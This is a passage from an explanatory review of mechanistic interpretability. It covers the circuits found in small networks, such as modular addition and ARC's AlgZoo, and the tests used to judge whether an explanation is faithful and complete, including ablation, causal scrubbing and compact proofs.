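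It is less clear how sparse a model has to be. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models of about 416 million parameters to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, with up to 90% of the weights at zero. At 90%, a neuron that could read 2,048 numbers from the residual stream still reads about 200, while a neuron at OpenAI's sparsest setting would read only a handful.

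## Small networks that have been explained almost completely

One way to test an explanation of part of a network is to rewrite that part from scratch, using only the explanation, and see whether the copy works. Researchers did this for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Others have since explained a few small networks almost completely.

### Curve detectors written by hand

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in stages. Early layers detect edges at various angles, and later layers combine them into lines and short curves, which feed the ten curve detectors in layer 3b. All ten follow the same pattern at different rotations, so someone who understands one understands most of the rest.

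In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that sets the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with the curve detectors, without copying the weights from the trained network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that these handwritten neurons and the originals respond similarly to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations.

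In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, Nanda writes that the circuit has about 50,000 parameters and that inserting the handwritten neurons into the network "(mostly)" recovered its original performance, but gives no figure for how much. Nanda also lists as open questions how much performance a handwritten version can recover and whether it could handle colour. The evidence is therefore strong for drawings of curves but vaguer for photographs.

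The explanation is also incomplete. *Curve Detectors* reports that barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift a detector's activation by several standard deviations, which a reader would not expect from the label "curve detector". The ten neurons leave some orientations poorly covered. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that fill gaps in this coverage and are not apparent from single neurons.

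*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the neurons and the autoencoder's units are both parts of a single continuous representation of orientation. Its method learns small groups of directions together, and one group covers every orientation. Part of this representation repeats every 180° instead of every 360°, which explains why some families of curve neurons respond the same way to a curve and to that curve turned upside down.

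The curve team expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months, although they say they understood the basics at first glance. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 or so neurons quite well. Olah also said that no one yet understood any non-trivial neural network, and challenged the field to understand just one.

### Addition on a circle

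*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) came much closer to a full explanation by studying a network that does only one thing, modular addition. People add hours on a clock this way. For example, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In the paper's main experiment, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then return to 0.

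The network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 512 neurons and just over 226,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of those right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The network adds by turning numbers into angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. For each number a, the network's lookup table stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), which together give the position of a on a circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the values for a and b:

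cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These give the position of the sum on the same circle. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because going all the way round the circle leads back to the start. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them as weights. The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise.

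Addition modulo 7 is small enough to work out by hand. If a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8 and the answer is 1. With k = 1, the number 3 becomes the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The first two formulas combine these into (0.62, 0.78), which is the position of 1 on the circle. The table shows the scores at this frequency and at double the frequency.

| Answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
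|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers, 0 and 2. At double the frequency, the closest wrong answers are 4 and 5. No wrong answer scores high at both frequencies, so adding the two scores raises the margin to 1.60. Using several frequencies matters much more with 113 possible answers, because any single frequency then gives a margin of only about 0.0015. The trained network uses five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

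### Testing the explanation of addition

If the explanation is right, the network should need only these five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss a lot, while keeping all five and removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

They ran a similar test on the neurons. According to the explanation, the output weights should use only ten quantities from the neurons, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing just those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

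The researchers also tried replacing individual neurons with formulas. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. The formulas fit the remaining 79 neurons less well, and the researchers did not replace them in this test.

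These percentages are changes to a very small number, since the intact network's loss is only 0.00000024. Still, a simplified network does better than the real one, so the real one must contain something that slightly harms its predictions. The explanation is incomplete because it leaves this out, though the omission hardly matters to someone who wants to know how the network adds.

The researchers also used the explanation to study training, by measuring how well partly trained versions of the network did with only the identified frequencies, and without them. The circuit for addition developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. Performance improved suddenly afterwards, as the penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers, so someone tracking only accuracy would have thought the network learned to add at that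 point.

### Clocks, pizzas and card shuffles

Researchers call this algorithm the clock. Some networks trained on modular addition use other algorithms, the best known of which is the pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work showing that changing the training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms.

The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the points for a and b. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to identify the line. In the example modulo 7, the midpoint for 3 and 5 is 0.62 from the centre. The midpoint for 0 and 1, which have the same answer, is 0.90 from the centre on the opposite side.

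The numbers 2 and 6 also give this answer, but their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, which makes the signal weak. The clock algorithm doesn't have this weakness, so a researcher can tell the two algorithms apart by checking whether the network's confidence depends on the difference between a and b.

To identify the line, the network has to treat opposite directions as the same, which it can do by doubling the midpoint's angle. A ReLU can't multiply, so it is not obvious how neurons would do this. Similarly, the formulas that Nanda and colleagues fitted describe what the neurons output but not how ReLUs produce it.

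In the pizza algorithm, the layer doubles the angle by combining many neurons, none of which doubles it alone. Suppose each neuron has a preferred direction φ and outputs ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) when the midpoint is at angle θ. If many neurons have preferred directions spread evenly around the circle, multiplying each output by a fixed weight of cos(2φ) and adding the results gives almost exactly a multiple of cos(2θ). The layer is in effect estimating an integral from a sample of points.

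*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis from modular addition to other groups. A group is a set of actions that can be combined and undone, such as all the ways of shuffling five cards. Sines and cosines don't work for shuffles, so the generalized algorithm represents each action as a matrix. It multiplies the matrices for actions a and b, then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a possible answer c. If c is right, the final product is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

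The score is the sum of the numbers on the result's diagonal. With one simple choice of matrices for five cards, this sum is the number of cards that end up where they started, which is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the clock's score.

The evidence is mixed on whether all such networks use one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes earlier findings of no similarities across different group tasks. Even on modular addition, one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The paper itself, however, argues that a common algorithm underlies the different solutions.

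*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) gives some support for the general approach. It studied an image generator trained to do modular addition with pictures of numbers. In the simplest setup, with one picture per number, this very different network also used periodic features and the trigonometric identities. A researcher starting on a new network would know what to look for, but would still have to check which version of the method it had learned.

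### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published *AlgZoo*, a set of even smaller networks that are surprisingly hard to explain. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are all trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second-largest.

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Trained network's accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's handwritten version | Does ARC understand the trained network? |
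|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

The handwritten network for two numbers is simple enough to describe in full. It has two neurons, and it reads x and then y:

1. After reading x, the neurons hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x).
2. Each neuron then subtracts its own value and adds the other's. One also adds y and the other subtracts it. After the ReLU, they hold ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y).
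3. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which is always y − x. The score for the second position is x − y.

If the numbers are 2 and 5, the scores are 3 and −3. The network outputs the first position, which is correct because 2 is the second-largest number.

The trained network has the same general pattern, but its weights are less tidy. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the scores is a weighted difference of x and y. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the weights on x and y should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated that the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to the measured rate.

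This explanation is unusually complete because it accounts for the network's mistakes as well as its successes. ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of a network's performance derived from its structure rather than from running it on examples. One test is whether the estimate is at least as accurate as random testing with the same amount of computing. The estimate for this network was far more efficient, since random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to match its accuracy.

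To judge whether an explanation gives a full understanding, ARC also counts the surprising facts about the weights that it relies on. The checks on the 10-parameter network come to about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC thinks plausibly matches how much training had to adjust the network. Checking every region would not work for a deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and the estimate was roughly as efficient as random testing.

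The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, and ARC can explain some of them well. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one. Another holds how much the latest number raised the maximum. After the network reads 3 and then 9, for example, these neurons hold about 3 and 6. Others compare the latest number with the maximum of a list that leaves out one of the recent numbers. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number, because the second-largest becomes the maximum when the largest is left out.

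ARC used this idea to write a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate. But 11 of the trained network's 16 neurons remain, most of them with many connections, and ARC hasn't matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handwritten version. ARC also hasn't kept track of the approximations in its explanation, so it can't use the explanation to calculate how often the trained network is wrong. Writing a better network shows that ARC understands the task, but it doesn't explain why the trained one fails 4.7% of the time. ARC says that estimating this network's error rate as efficiently as random testing does would be a major research breakthrough, and has set this as an open challenge.

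The modular addition network has more than 500 times as many parameters as this one, yet researchers understand its algorithm much better. This is partly because ARC wants a fuller explanation, one that derives the network's accuracy from its weights, which Nanda and colleagues did not attempt. The modular addition network is also repetitive, with hundreds of neurons doing similar things at only five frequencies. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain.

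### How much this says about language models

Modular addition and finding the second-largest number both have short, exact solutions. Someone who knows trigonometry can recognize the formula for modular addition in a network's weights. Nobody has a formula for predicting the next word of a news article, so researchers studying a language model don't know what algorithm to look for. Much of what the model needs is a large collection of separate facts about the world, and a complete explanation would have to include them all.

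The curve detectors are better evidence because they come from a network trained to classify photographs, a task that also has no short solution. They show that some parts of a network that solves a complicated task can have simple explanations. But curves are easy to define and draw, and the ten detectors are nearly rotated copies of one another. Most of what a language model represents doesn't have this symmetry.

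A network may need a long explanation even when its task has a short solution. Children can learn a short method for ordinary addition, but Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several parallel paths instead. Its training never required it to find a single method for addition, and it had many other things to learn. The modular addition network was trained on only one task, with a penalty on large weights that favoured the general solution over memorized answers.

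ARC argues that fully understanding its tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. This is a strong reason to doubt that all of a language model's behaviour will be explained soon, but a weaker reason to expect any particular circuit to be unreadable, since having so few neurons may make a small network harder to read. ARC's own clear solution to the ten-number task needed 22 neurons, more than the trained network's 16 but far fewer than the millions in a language model.

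Even readable circuits take a lot of work to reverse engineer. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a great deal of manual effort and that larger models will probably require automated methods. ARC is working on algorithms that would estimate a network's behaviour from its structure without a person having to understand each step. It describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

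## How to tell whether an explanation is complete

ARC's account of its 10-parameter network predicts how often the network fails. No explanation of a language model comes near that standard, so researchers rely on weaker tests. Some only check that a label fits a few examples. The most demanding tests use the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network.

### Reading the strongest examples

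The simplest way to check a unit's label is to read the text that activates the unit most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this check can go badly wrong, using four collections of text to study BERT, a language model from Google.

Someone who had read only one collection of text would have confidently mislabeled unit 221, because the sentences that most activated it had a different pattern in each collection. In Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, they began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

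Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the sentences that most strongly activated a BERT unit or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, but in only 14% of the random sets. Each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of sentences. Random directions also produced patterns in 82% of cases. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to share a theme.

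These units are the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a sentence, not neurons in an MLP layer. No function such as ReLU acts on them one at a time, so there was less reason to expect each to have its own meaning. We can therefore conclude little about MLP neurons from this result, but it shows that a convincing theme is weak evidence, since a random direction can produce one too.

### A circuit that picks out a name

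Testing a circuit requires changing the model and seeing what happens. The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

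Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They started with the heads that directly change the final scores and worked backwards, replacing one head's contribution at a time with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The circuit finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other.

| Heads | Number | What they do |
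|---|---|---|
| Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| Subject-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

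If the model works by discarding a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the general idea, although the researchers admit that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit. They also don't fully understand what the heads do in these longer passages.

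### Removing the circuit, or everything else

One test is to ablate the parts an explanation includes. If the behaviour gets worse, the parts matter, but the explanation may still be far from complete. A radio stops working without its fuse, but the fuse doesn't explain how the radio works. Ablation can also make the behaviour worse just by giving later layers inputs they never normally receive.

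A harder test is to ablate everything the explanation leaves out, because the remaining parts have to produce the behaviour by themselves. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. The gap shrank by 13%, giving a faithfulness score of 87%.

That figure covers only the attention heads. The MLP layers stayed intact, although the model can't do the task when every MLP layer after the first is removed. The averages also preserve whatever the sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit explains only which name the model chooses and not why it chooses a name at all.

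A less complete circuit can score better. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its gap was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's gap differed from the model's by 0.46.

Researchers can check whether a circuit is missing parts by removing the same attention heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then seeing whether performance drops equally in both. Suppose a model has two identical pathways, either of which is enough to do the task. A circuit containing only one of them is faithful, meaning it reproduces the model's behavior, but it is incomplete. Removing that pathway from both reveals the gap, because the circuit stops working while the model still works using the other pathway.

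The 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, too many to test. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But it was incomplete by a strict test, in which they searched for subsets whose removal affected the circuit and the model most differently. The difference reached 3.09 points, or 87% of the original gap. Most of the subsets they found mixed heads from several classes and made no obvious sense.

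Circuits can also include edges they don't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined six circuits from earlier research and found that two worked about as well without 20% of their edges.

### How the ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines the faithfulness score using the indirect-object circuit, because it is the most studied circuit in any language model. The paper keeps the circuit the same and varies the details of the test.

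| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges between parts instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower, most clearly when ablating whole heads |
| Ablate at every token, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Take the average activation over more sentences | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Much higher |

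Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. The version that best matches the original hypothesis, with specific edges and token positions, had a median well above 100%.

The result also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the whole model has gaps of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has gaps of 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's average gap gives 89%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

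The example also shows that a circuit can match the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The real circuit's scores on single sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct ablation, because the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the edge seems unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero removes the position information, so the edge seems essential. Both results are correct, because the first ablation tests whether the model needs information that varies between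 inputs, while the second tests whether it needs anything the edge carries. A faithfulness score of 87% therefore means little unless the researcher also says how the ablation was done.

### Self-repair and heads that oppose the answer

Ablation measures what a part contributes only if the other parts behave as before, and in language models they often don't. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the gap shrank by only 5% because the backup heads took over, an effect researchers call self-repair.

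Suppose a head adds 2 points to the gap, and other heads make up 1.9 of those points when it is removed. A researcher who removes the head measures a loss of 0.1 and concludes that it hardly matters. Removing the head can also make a backup head look like a normal part of the mechanism, even though the backup head usually does something else.

Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation was caused by dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the compensation in Pythia-1B on ordinary text and found that it is imperfect but affects many heads in the later layers.

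*The Hydra Effect* also found late MLP layers that lower the score of the most likely token. Such a layer could cause some self-repair without any backup. If it always cuts that token's advantage by 30%, removing a head that adds 2 points to the advantage reduces the final advantage by only 1.4 points.

The negative name movers create a different problem. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident, which would increase its loss when it is wrong. Because their effects are negative, omissions can cancel out. A circuit that leaves out one head worth 1 point and another worth −1 gets a perfect score with two parts missing. This may be why the simpler circuit matched the model so closely.

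### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a stricter test that also changes activations inside the circuit. A researcher first states what each part computes. A program then replaces each part's activation with one from another input on which the part computes the same thing, according to the explanation. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

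Suppose a model takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and the third doesn't matter. Since (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, the program can run the model on (5, 6, 7) using A's activation from (8, 0, 4). In the same run, it can take B's activation from another input whose second number is above 3, and the supposedly irrelevant activations from random inputs. It repeats these swaps at every step back to the input, so one run may combine dozens of inputs.

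Swapping in activations from other inputs can expose mistakes that ordinary ablation misses. Suppose someone claims that the subject-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small pass on only the position of the first "John". Testing this claim would mean replacing the heads' activations with those from a sentence that repeats "Tom" in the same positions. The heads also pass on the name, so the swap should make the model perform worse. Ablating everything outside the circuit would not reveal the mistake, because the heads would still pass on the right name.

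Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. A score of 100% means the model did as well as usual, and 0% means it did as badly as if someone had shuffled the correct answers. Two partial explanations scored 88% and 84%, but combining them reduced the score to 72%. More detailed explanations tend to score lower because they allow more swaps.

The researchers also tested an explanation of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, these heads predict B after the next A. A simple version of the explanation recovered only 35% of performance. A second version, which let the heads compare three tokens instead of one and let information travel by several extra routes, recovered 86%. The second version may score higher partly because it treats fewer details of the input as irrelevant. An explanation in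 which every detail matters would score 100% without explaining anything, because it allows no swaps.

Causal scrubbing can still pass a wrong explanation. If two properties always occur together in the test data, it can't determine which one a part of the model detects. It can also overrate an explanation that ignores heads opposing a rule the model uses. When the rule gives the right answer, those heads only reduce performance, so scrambling them improves it.

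The scores are also hard to interpret. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers regretted thinking they knew what the numbers meant. A score of 50% might mean that an explanation is mostly right but leaves out small details, or that it is basically wrong. According to another comment, the explanation of modular addition held up well, but results for the indirect-object circuit were mediocre. One of the researchers later wrote that few people adopted the method because it was a nuisance to implement and showed that explanations were bad.

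### An explanation that weakened in a new format

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation only on the inputs researchers supply, so an explanation may pass and then fail on other kinds of input. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers studied how it picks the letter that matches the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but not how it works out which answer is right.

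One circuit for answering multiple-choice questions was a success by the usual standards. Its 45 parts, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, together supply 80% of the direct push towards the right letter. Copying these parts' activations from one question into another usually made the model give the first question's letter.

Lieberum and colleagues next tried to work out what the parts represent. Some of the heads attend to the letter of the right answer. The researchers reduced these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance, and guessed that the dimensions represent an item's place in a list. If so, the heads should work just as well with other letters.

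Changing the punctuation or removing the introduction to the question made no significant difference. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to use both a general signal for an item's place in a list and something specific to the usual letters. Chinchilla itself did badly when numbers replaced the letters, so that version of the test provides little evidence about the explanation.

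Lieberum and colleagues also wrote the heads' operation as a few lines of pseudocode. They concluded that names such as "item_nums" are correct only to a first approximation, and that a more detailed analysis would probably have to keep the original linear algebra. This is a serious problem for complete reverse engineering, which is supposed to produce names that are both readable and accurate.

### Simulating activations from a description

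Causal scrubbing takes every activation from a real run of the model, so an explanation has to specify which inputs are interchangeable but doesn't have to predict any activation. Tigges and colleagues used a harder test on single neurons, replacing the real activations with ones that a language model predicted from the written explanation.

Their descriptions worked fairly well when neurons fire strongly, but passing the full test would also require simulating weak activations and replacing many neurons at once. That would be much harder, because small errors in thousands of neurons can add up.

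Even a perfect result would leave some things unexplained. A description can predict when a neuron fires without explaining how earlier layers make it fire, so describing every neuron might still not produce a computational graph. The model doing the simulation may also fill in missing details from its own knowledge. For instance, the description "text about the Titanic" doesn't mention the ship's captain, but a good simulator can supply the name.

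### Proving a minimum accuracy

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an explanation by whether it makes possible a short proof that a network's accuracy is at least some figure close to its true accuracy. Such a proof can cover every input of a given kind.

The proof has to be short, and its bound on accuracy has to be tight. Proving that accuracy is at least zero is trivial, and anyone can find the exact accuracy without understanding the network by running it on every input and counting the correct answers.

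The researchers tested the idea on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer. The task was to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. In every network, the head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the result can't exceed the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

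| Strategy | Operations | Proven minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the head | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, but without a way of tightening the worst-case estimates | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because a head's output is a weighted average. For example, if the network gives the correct answer for every list made from 40, a final 30 and copies of 5, and for every such list with 12 in place of 5, it must also be correct when 5 and 12 appear together, as in 5, 12, 40, 30. The proof can therefore skip most of the inputs and reuse many intermediate results.

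The third strategy also relies on the head giving little attention to small numbers. It treats all the numbers well below the largest as a group and assumes the worst case for them, which saves time but lowers the proven minimum. Shorter proofs generally gave lower minimums. Among proofs of the same length, the minimum tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, so the minimum also measures how faithful the explanation is.

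The main obstacle is the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out. Ordinary ablation replaces these parts with typical values, but a proof has to hold for the most damaging values possible. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the head's matrices separately, each error was small. But the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proven minimum useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a network.

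Gross and colleagues also tested 604 models on lists of various lengths, but left networks with MLP layers and more complex tasks to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, however it was produced, and cites two follow-up studies. This is true in principle, but errors can combine further with each additional layer, so a useful proof about a large language model looks far off. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of errors instead of assuming the worst, and ARC is attempting something similar.

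A proof also covers only what someone can specify formally, which is easy for "outputs the largest number" but not for "never sabotages the code it writes."

### A score of zero

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, has written that every existing interpretability method scores zero on the strongest metrics anyone can think of. Gao presumably means explanations of whole models, since explanations of small circuits have scored much higher under causal scrubbing. Researchers therefore have to use weaker metrics. Gao finds this encouraging because the field can measure its progress by passing increasingly strict tests, and it is nowhere near running out of them. Gao compares this with AI capabilities, which have improved very quickly even though nobody has a precise definition of general intelligence.

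Gao cites the move from the indirect-object circuit to sparse circuits as an example of progress. The older circuit has 26 whole heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. OpenAI's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test was also slightly stricter, because it replaced the rest of the model with averages over all kinds of training text instead of sentences like those in the task. Gao acknowledges that this test is still weaker than full causal scrubbing, and that the comparison isn't entirely fair because OpenAI trained new models to be readable.

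A metric that gives every method zero can't show which method is better, so for now researchers have to measure progress on weaker metrics. Scores on those metrics can change with the details of the ablation, so comparing scores from different years requires keeping those details fixed. Gao expects researchers to find flaws in their metrics and replace them, as in any healthy field, but thinks they have little incentive to meet stricter tests, because a circuit that passes one may look no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easier test. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite several recent calls for claims that other researchers can reproduce and potentially disprove, and propose a common framework for evaluating them.

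Low scores led one *Causal Scrubbing* author, who called the paper's explanations unimpressive, to doubt that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toys. This author thinks researchers should judge their methods by how much they help with practical tasks. Today's low scores are compatible with both this view and Gao's opposite one. If Gao is right, scores on a fixed, strict test should rise over the next few years.

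## Whether a single correct circuit exists and can be found

Different explanations of the same network can pass the same strict tests. Even if only one is right, finding it may take longer than any computer can run, and someone may have built the network to keep it from being found.

### Two circuits in one small network

A network small enough to check by hand shows how rivals arise. Its inputs, x and y, are each 0 or 1, and it has to decide whether they differ. It has four neurons:

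- A = ReLU(x − y)
- B = ReLU(y − x)
- C = ReLU(x + y)
- D = ReLU(x + y − 1)

The score is A + B + C − 2D, and the network answers "different" if the score is above 0.5.

| x, y | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher keeps some of the neurons and sets the others to zero. Of the 16 possible selections, six still give all four right answers. Four of those six contain a neuron that the researcher could also remove. The other two, A with B and C with D, share no neurons and work differently. A and B check whether either input is larger than the other, while C and D count the ones and subtract two if both inputs are ones. Two researchers could each report a different one of these circuits, and setting the remaining neurons to zero would support both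 reports.

The completeness test reveals the mistake, because the whole network still works without A and B. The network actually uses both methods and adds the results. This kind of ambiguity comes from searching for the smallest circuit that works, which isn't the goal of complete reverse engineering.

Labels can also be ambiguous. In the circuit of C and D, neuron C might represent how many inputs are 1, or only whether at least one is. If the second label is right, swapping C's activations on (1, 1) and (0, 1) should make no difference. The swap never changes the circuit's answer, so both labels pass if they only have to predict the answer. But it changes the score from 1 to 2 on (0, 1) and from 0 to −1 on (1, 1), which only the counting label allows. The number of explanations that pass therefore depends partly on how much of the output they have to predict.

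*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Méloux and colleagues that studied this ambiguity by listing all the candidate explanations of tiny networks trained on logical functions. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also fit the same network, and a single algorithm could fit it in more than one place. These were all explanations of the same network, whereas different networks had learned the rival methods for modular addition.

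Nobody can list every candidate circuit in a language model, but researchers can also arrive at several distinct circuits for the same behaviour there, depending on how they carry out the analysis. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Some researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. They need an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. To test the match, they run the network on one input, replace one variable with its value from another input, translate the result back into activations, and finish the run. The match is perfect if the network's output is always the same as the algorithm's output after the same replacement.

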